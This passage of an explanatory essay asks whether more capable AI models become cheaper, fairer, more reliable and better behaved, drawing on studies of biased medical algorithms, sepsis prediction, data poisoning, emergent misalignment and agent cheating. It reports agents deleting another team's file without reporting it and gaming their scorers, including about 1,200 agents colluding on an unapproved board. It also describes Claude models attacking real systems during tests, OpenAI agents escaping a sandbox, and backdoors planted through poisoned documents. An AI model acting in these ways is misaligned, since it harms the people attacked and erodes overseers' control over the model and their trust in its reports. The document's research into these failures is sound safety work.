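At that rate, a machine that did task A for 0.49 units would do it for 0.05 about 11 months later. So-so automation would soon give way to the kind Jones wants, and a company that pursued only frontier performance would also be supplying cheap office software a year or two later. Competition should help pass the savings on to customers. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best free-to-download models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. A company would struggle to keep charging 0.49 for something that customers could soon run themselves.

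Other measurements give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of a 10-fold to 1,000-fold decline a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year in 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the 11 months would become just over three years. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for every word.

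These results don't necessarily conflict. Epoch AI estimates the least a careful buyer could pay for a level of ability that earlier models had already reached, while Zhu's price per task is closer to what buyers pay as they move to newer models. Epoch AI's measure is more relevant to routine office work, since a firm that only wants its forms processed needn't buy the newest model. But Zhu also found that leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changed the adjusted figure by about two thirds, and Epoch AI's figures also depend on test scores.

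A rapid fall in price also gives workers less time to change occupation. If so-so automation becomes excellent within 11 months, an office worker who needs a two-year qualification to move will spend more than half of those two years competing with the better machine. Slower progress would give more people time to move, but everyone would spend longer with a machine that brings little benefit.

Routine automation also has to be reliable, as well as cheap, to be worth having. If a model fills in forms for almost nothing but someone must check every line, the checking uses up much of the savings. If the firm skipped the checking and left customers to find the mistakes, it would save the clerks' wages, but the errors would cost customers much of what they gained from lower prices, and the result would be so-so automation however cheap the model became.

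## How faulty training data makes AI tools harmful, and whether better models fix it

A person who checks the forms an AI model fills in will catch many of its occasional slips. Mistakes the model learned from its training data are harder to catch, because it repeats them in every similar case and each one may look reasonable. Training data are the examples a model learns from. Each example has a target, the number or answer the model should give, and training adjusts the model to bring its outputs as close to the targets as possible.

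More capable models match their training targets more closely and learn more from each example. Both are improvements if the data are sound, but the effect of faulty data depends on the kind of fault.

### Medical spending in place of medical need

American health systems run programmes that give very ill patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide whom to offer them to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest such tools. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The study used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital.

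Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified. Their share would have risen to 46.5 per cent if the hospital had replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.

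The tool did not use race, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, not how ill the patient would be. Its cost predictions were good, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive.

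A better predictor wouldn't have helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 per illness on patients in group A and $1,500 on patients in group B, and offers a place to anyone with a predicted cost above $7,000. A patient with four illnesses will then cost $8,000 in group A and $6,000 in group B. With a crude predictor that is $1,500 too high half the time and $1,500 too low the other half, each of these patients gets a place half the time. With a predictor whose errors are below $1,000, the patient from group A always gets a place and the equally ill patient from group B never does. Greater accuracy therefore makes this particular unfairness worse, though the crude predictor is no remedy, since it treats the two patients alike only by accident and also wastes places on healthier people.

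Changing the target worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the hospital's data, using the same method for each. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of those with the highest scores when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness predictor was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, so it would have been less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to save money.

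Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if enrolment had depended on the score alone, and 29.2 per cent if places had gone to patients with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were working on a better version for a future release.

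### Groups missing from the data

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong about up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The companies kept their training photographs secret, but Buolamwini and Gebru examined two collections of faces that researchers used as standard tests. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other.

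A test set made up mostly of lighter-skinned people can make a bad product look good. If software makes errors on 1 per cent of lighter-skinned people and 20 per cent of darker-skinned people, and the test set is 80 per cent lighter-skinned, the average error is only 4.8 per cent, which gives a developer who looks only at the average little reason to investigate.

The companies soon released new versions. In a 2019 follow-up, Buolamwini and a colleague found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and these were wrong about darker-skinned women 31 and 23 per cent of the time, respectively. Publicity seems to have influenced the companies named in the first study more than their competitors.

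Progress in AI often helps with this fault, because developers usually build stronger models by training them on more data, which tends to include more kinds of people. But the improvement comes from the added examples. A more powerful model trained on the old photographs would still have had few examples of darker-skinned women to learn from, so Farrell and Shalizi's warning about errors in rare cases still applies.

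### A sepsis predictor that relied on doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic's medical records software serves 54 per cent of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), so the model spread to hundreds of hospitals.

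Epic's sepsis model suffered from leakage, which means that the training data contain clues that will be missing or useless when people need the prediction. One input was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis in the training data by when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model could therefore do well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which wouldn't help the doctor.

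Researchers usually grade such a model by how often it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than one who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Epic reported grades of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent check of nearly 40,000 hospital stays, which found a grade of only 0.63 after excluding alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis.

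In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then measured how much the model depended on clinicians' actions. They used records of 77,582 stays and counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a blood lactate test as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | Grade | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
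| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% |

The model did slightly worse than chance when an early warning would have been most useful. Some of the decline may be because hospitals have less information about patients early in a stay. But leakage matters a great deal, because in 85 per cent of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria.

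Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021. The company also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The second version, released in 2022, uses a more flexible type of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its grades ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. They fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis.

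The new version still raises many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flags develop sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that begins within the next 12 hours. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives. And a better version helps only where hospitals install it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

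Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the local training at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to a more capable model alone. If Epic had kept the old data, a more capable model would probably have relied on the antibiotic orders at least as much, because they were an easy clue. It might then have scored higher on tests without being any more useful to doctors.

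### Documents that someone has tampered with

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents that teach a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests miss the problem. Researchers call this attack data poisoning and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

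*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of malicious documents to poison a large model as a small one. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models safer because they train on more of it. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

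In these experiments, 250 documents were enough for every size of model, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An earlier study assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

A larger model is trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poisoned documents, but it also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest this as one reason why larger models were no better protected. An attacker therefore seems to need the same number of poisoned documents for a more capable model. The attack may even be easier in practice, since a developer who collects more of the web gives the attacker more places to plant those documents.

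The result may not hold for the largest models, since 13 billion parameters is small by today's standards, or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. But when the researchers poisoned a later stage of training to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

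### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a general model to their own work by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour went far beyond anything in the new training data.

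The effect was real but less frequent than the best-known examples suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions the original researchers had selected as interesting, but in only 6 per cent of its answers to 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Training on bad advice can cause the same problem as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and saw the same effect each time. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle mistakes did slightly more damage than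 obvious ones, which is worrying because people are more likely to overlook them.

Wang and colleagues think this happens because of the characters a model learns about from its original training text, such as a careless or malicious adviser. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model act more like that adviser, who also behaves badly in other ways. To test this, they looked for patterns of activity inside the model that grew stronger after fine-tuning. One was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

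Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models and traced them to kinds of web page. They searched a million documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Such stories aren't faulty data in themselves, and a model that knew nothing about villains would understand novels poorly. They become a problem when later training leads the model to imitate them.

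This kind of generalisation requires some ability, so more capable models might be more susceptible to it. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this when they trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. However, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between size and susceptibility, and the two newest models changed least.

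The two results may not conflict. All eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters or fewer, so their study couldn't show what happens above 200 billion. Insecure code also had no measurable effect on these models' average score on the original eight questions, which fits the finding that smaller models resist it. Other kinds of bad data had much larger effects. The newest models' results are encouraging but uncertain. One of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached only some of its parts.

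Developers can do quite a lot about this fault. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have prevented it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill they were trying to teach. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the damage from insecure code with 120 examples of correct code. But developers first have to notice the problem. Domingues and colleagues found that models can do well on the usual eight questions while becoming noticeably more deceptive or discriminatory.

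### Bias in recent language models

Language models learn from such varied text, and go through so many rounds of later training, that researchers can rarely trace a bias to one fault in the data. They can still measure the bias by changing a single detail in the input, such as an applicant's name, and comparing the model's decisions.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for hiring bias, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. An older pattern of favouring White applicants was gone from every model released in 2024 or later. These models either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, favoured men by 1.9 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex.

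A gap of 3 percentage points means that if 10,000 equally good applicants from each group applied, about 300 more would succeed in one group than in the other. The bias changed direction in newer models and varied with the developer and the size of the model, so models have not simply become fairer as they became more capable. Developers may have overcorrected when trying to remove the old bias, though the audit doesn't establish this.

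A model can also treat applicants differently in the reasons it gives for refusing them, which approval rates don't measure. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open models on real mortgage applications, in versions that placed the applicant in a mostly White or a mostly minority neighbourhood. The models gave different reasons for refusing the two versions. Instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably help, and across the models they widened the gap in how often the stated reason was just "Other". An applicant can hardly contest "Other", because it doesn't identify anything to correct, such as a mistake about income. These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models, but a lender might well choose a small model because it is cheap.

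Wong and colleagues checked Epic's new sepsis model, which is not a language model, for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no major differences beyond that. The referral software that Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed had no such check.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

When a tool predicts the wrong thing, its developer can choose another target, but the new target can have the same weakness. For instance, the number of chronic illnesses in a patient's records depends partly on how often the patient sees a doctor, so it may understate the needs of people who rarely do. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure, which confirmed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Checking a proposed target for such weaknesses might be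 one of the better uses of a stronger language model here, as long as the developer is willing to act on the answer.

Testing a tool where people will use it is the best way to find leakage and groups missing from the training data, and it also shows how to set the tool up. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold of Epic's new model at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. Hospitals and employers also need to repeat the tests when a supplier updates its model, since the bias in hiring changed direction between generations of models. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools (*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026).

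A local test is useful only if it measures the right thing. The health tool would have passed any test of how well it predicted spending. Testers are also unlikely to find a backdoor unless they happen to use the trigger phrase.

Developers who record where their data came from can remove everything from a source that turns out to contain poisoned data or bad fine-tuning examples, then retrain the model. Finding 250 poisoned documents on the whole web is close to hopeless, but fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on verifying the data they use near the end of training. In their experiments, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The internal pattern linked to bad characters was already more active at 5 per cent, so developers who monitor it might know to inspect the data before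 the model's answers show anything wrong.

Good records do little about a wrong target, however. The hospital knew exactly where its spending figures came from, and the figures were correct.

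## Whether more capable models are more reliable and better behaved

A model trained on sound data can still get a task right one time and wrong the next, or complete it in a way its user would not have allowed. If these faults shrink as models become more capable, developers will get reliable, well-behaved tools without working on reliability or behavior separately.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety rose with capability among earlier language models. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely that score correlated with the results of various safety tests. More capable models did better on tests of ethical knowledge and were less likely to repeat common misconceptions, but they also scored higher on tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.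 Social bias and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, were much less correlated with capability.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A company can do this without lying, because a more capable model does score better on some safety tests. They wanted safety researchers to concentrate on the problems that capability doesn't solve by itself. But Ren and colleagues mostly tested how models answer questions, whereas today's agents can also delete files and issue refunds.

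### Reliability as accuracy rose

Narayanan, Kapoor and four colleagues at Princeton tested agents for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They circulated a draft in February 2026 and later published a version with newer models. The later version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, though stronger models now exist.

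The agents worked on two sets of tasks. One has 165 general assignments, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In the other, the agent deals with airline customers and can change their bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors.

To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made some of the agent's tools fail. They measured predictability by asking the agent after each task how confident it was. They had another model check for safety violations, such as charging a customer the wrong amount. They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but serious failures.

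One measure of how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs scores 1, but one that succeeds in four out of five scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because its user knows not to give it that task.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but reliability rose only a little, and hardly at all on the general assignments. Agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same task. Capability seemed to help with safety, since each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules.

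Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives scores for all 15 agents, shows that more accurate agents were generally more reliable. The correlation between accuracy and reliability was 0.92 (1 would mean that they rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated). But the differences in reliability were modest, and comparing the most and least reliable agents shows that most of the difference came from one component.

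| | Most reliable agent | Least reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 17% |
| Consistency | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The predictability score is based on the Brier score, the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise that score by getting more tasks right without becoming any better at recognising its failures. Ren and colleagues had already found that Brier scores correlate closely with capability, so much of the apparent gain in reliability may be the gain in accuracy counted again.

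A better test of self-knowledge is whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. On the scale used for the sepsis predictors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent had the lowest score.

The February draft understated how consistent the agents were. Because of a mistake in the formula, a task counted as completely inconsistent unless the agent always succeeded or always failed. Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30 to 75 per cent in the draft and from 55 to 87 per cent in the final version, which also has newer models and repaired test software. The main conclusion did not change, but it is based on two sets of tasks, which are a small sample of what people use agents for.

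The Princeton team accepts that an agent that never makes mistakes would also be reliable. In *New Paper*, a summary of the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that reliability would stop mattering as a separate issue in high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. They calculate that agents would be perfectly reliable within three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they guess that going from 90 to 99 per cent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9, though they say they could be wrong.

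### How small error rates add up

An agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still often fail at jobs with many steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, and one mistake spoils the result. The chance of finishing correctly is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the agent fails at nearly one job in five.

| Success per step | Success on a 20-step job | Success on a 100-step job | Longest job it finishes half the time | Longest job it finishes 99% of the time |
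|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 690 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | about 6,900 steps | 100 steps |

Each tenfold cut in an agent's error rate lets it take on jobs ten times longer, which looks like a dramatic gain in capability. But the longest job it finishes 99 per cent of the time is only about one sixty-ninth as long as the longest job it finishes half the time. A researcher could therefore report that an agent can do a 690-step job, while an employer would risk giving the same agent only a 10-step one.

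The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never fixes them. If the agent fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate on the 20-step job would rise from 82 to 90 per cent. More capable models may be better at fixing mistakes, and their reliability would then improve faster than their accuracy on each step. Mistakes can also make later steps harder. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a study in which 15 leading models did about 39 per cent worse when they received their instructions over several messages instead of all at once. This was mainly because the models became less reliable as the conversation went on.

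### How often agents cheat

While checking its software, the Princeton team found that agents had access to the answers to the general assignments and, in many cases, had gone straight to a website that hosted them. An agent that does this gets the task right, and only someone who reads the record of its actions will notice that it cheated.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without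 reporting it.

Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each version five times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
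| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The newer models from Anthropic and Google cheated much less than the older ones. The newer models are generally more capable, but their developers have also had more time to train them not to cheat, and we can't separate the two causes from the ranking alone. Capability alone doesn't explain the whole list well. For instance, all four models in the test that anyone can download cheated less often than Grok 4.7. The order near the top is also uncertain, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

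The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same behaviour in its tests of hacking ability, where models may attack only certain targets. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that a developer's training methods matter a great deal.

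The rate of cheating also depends on the test. In a trial by METR, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI. Gray Swan's 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore not a forecast of how often the model will cheat at work.

Mills's sources said that models cheat because training rewards them for passing tests. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on many tasks that it could pass by cheating, and *training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the cheating spread beyond training. The model's bad conduct was broader than the behaviour it had learned from, as in the emergent misalignment that follows training on bad advice.

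### Sympathetic advice that is unsafe to follow

A model can also behave badly while trying to help. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 400 requests for advice from fictional people whose circumstances leave them few options. They wrote the requests using reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations, and set them in more than 80 regions. The people asking don't spell out what limits their options, so the model has to infer it. Fifty-seven people who knew the countries concerned checked a random half of the scenarios and recognised the situation in 94.5 per cent of those.

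In one scenario, a Pakistani child whose family is trapped in debt bondage at a brick kiln asks for help. Models suggested that he communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness. In another, a woman in the Middle East faces pressure to marry the man who raped her, and models advised her to call the police. Doing so could put her in more danger, though it would be sensible in many countries.

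Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether the person could do what the model advised and whether doing it would be safe. Iranmanesh and colleagues call the first score "Capability", after the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is able to do. This section calls it "feasibility" to avoid confusion with the capability of the models. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24 per cent higher on feasibility than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (3.63 against 2.92), but slightly lower on safety (2.86 against 2.95). GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 per cent higher than GPT-5.5 on feasibility and 19 per cent higher on safety. Most of that gain in safety came from a lower risk of injury, arrest or death. The risk of punishment by the person's family, employer or community fell much less.

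In Iranmanesh and colleagues' table, better models tend to give safer advice, but the benefit becomes smaller and less certain near the top. They conclude, however, that safety doesn't follow capability. Across all 15 models, the feasibility and safety scores have a correlation of 0.92, mainly because the four weakest models did badly on both. Among the other 11, the correlation is about 0.65. Even the best safety score is only 3.08.

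The strongest models also sounded much more caring. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.76 for tone, so a frightened person might trust its advice more than its safety score justifies. These results depend on an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was also one of the models tested. But on a sample, its scores agreed well with those of people from the regions, and a second judge from another company gave similar scores.

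### Claude models in real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

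In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had encountered evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and kept going. It called this behaviour misaligned and the pursuit of the task reckless, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though its conclusions were unflattering. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* on a separate British evaluation in which agents also took unauthorised actions online.

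People made the first mistake in the Anthropic cases by telling the models something false. A model that fully believed it was in a simulation would have had no reason to stop. But once there was evidence against this, even a one-in-ten chance that the system was real should have been enough to make a model stop and ask. Stopping unnecessarily would only have taken some of the testers' time, while carrying on against a real system meant attacking someone who never agreed to be part of a test.

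A less capable model might have missed the evidence, but it might also have failed to break in. The incidents are therefore consistent with either expectation, that greater capability improves conduct or that it worsens it.

### Understanding the task and pursuing it harder

Optimists expect better models to be more accurate about what people want and what their own actions will cause. Many failures do come from misunderstanding. An agent that charges a customer twice usually does so by mistake, and the strongest agents in the Princeton study committed fewer violations of this kind. In *HearsayBench*, a model that can't work out that its user is a bonded labourer is unlikely to give good advice, and the best models were much better at working this out.

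Pessimists expect a stronger model to pursue its goal harder and to have more ways of achieving it. MIRI's survey describes agents that looked for workarounds when developers blocked a shortcut. In July, during another security test, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Weaker agents might have pursued the same score, but they would probably have got stuck much earlier.

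Better understanding prevents harm only if the model acts on it. AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misread the rules, which a more capable model should do less often, but greater capability does not fix the behaviour of the others, which understood the rules and broke them.

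The newest evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. All the actions were simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. In Gray Swan's tests, the later GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model. The two tests are too different to show whether OpenAI improved its training in between or whether its models behave well on office tasks but badly when a test involves hacking.

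Total harm could grow even if cheating becomes rarer, because people may trust the agent with more tasks and a more capable agent can do more damage each time it cheats. An agent that cheats on 10 per cent of 100 tasks cheats 10 times, while a successor that cheats on 1 per cent of 2,000 tasks cheats 20 times. Total harm falls only if the rate of cheating drops faster than use and damage together grow. A bank that gives its agent access to more accounts because the agent has become more trustworthy could lose more money than before.

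More capable models may also become better at hiding what they do, which would make a low measured rate harder to interpret. AISI already treats its figures as minimums, because the AI monitor that searches for cheating can miss some.

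## Misuse, and whether capability helps attackers more than defenders

An agent that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user is a criminal. Andreessen proposes using AI for defence as well. That works only if banks, hospitals and security teams gain at least as much from better models as their attackers do, and whether they do varies a lot between kinds of misuse.

### Measuring misuse

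The expected harm from a kind of misuse is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does. To find how much AI adds, we subtract the harm that the same people would have done with older software, search engines or hired help.

Suppose a gang of fraudsters writes 1,000 personal messages a month. Two per cent of them work, and each success costs the victim $5,000, so the gang steals $100,000. If AI makes the messages more convincing and 3 per cent work, the gang steals $150,000. If AI makes the messages no better but so cheap that the gang can send 10,000, it steals $1 million. With both changes it steals $1.5 million. In this example the lower cost increases the theft far more than the better quality does, so a mediocre model that anyone can use for free may do more harm than an excellent one that few people can get.

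The gang's alternatives also limit how much a careful developer can achieve. If the best model's developer shuts the gang out, but 2.8 per cent of messages from a free model work, the gang still steals $1.4 million.

Defenders can lower the chance that an attack succeeds, for instance with better spam filters, or limit the damage it does, for instance by keeping backups. If AI multiplies the number of attempts by ten, defenders have to cut one or the other to a tenth to keep the total harm from rising.

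Ability matters more when a single success could kill a huge number of people. Suppose ten groups each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a million deaths. The expected toll is 100 deaths. If AI raises each group's chance to one in 10,000, the expected toll rises to 1,000, but in both cases by far the most likely outcome is that every group fails. Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that the danger hasn't grown.

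### Cyberattacks

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that followed much of the standard security advice. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one had no planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

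*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automatic security software protected the computers, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also disabled one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most real organisations also rely on cloud services, which this network lacked. However, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. AISI tested what the models could do but did not measure their uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker.

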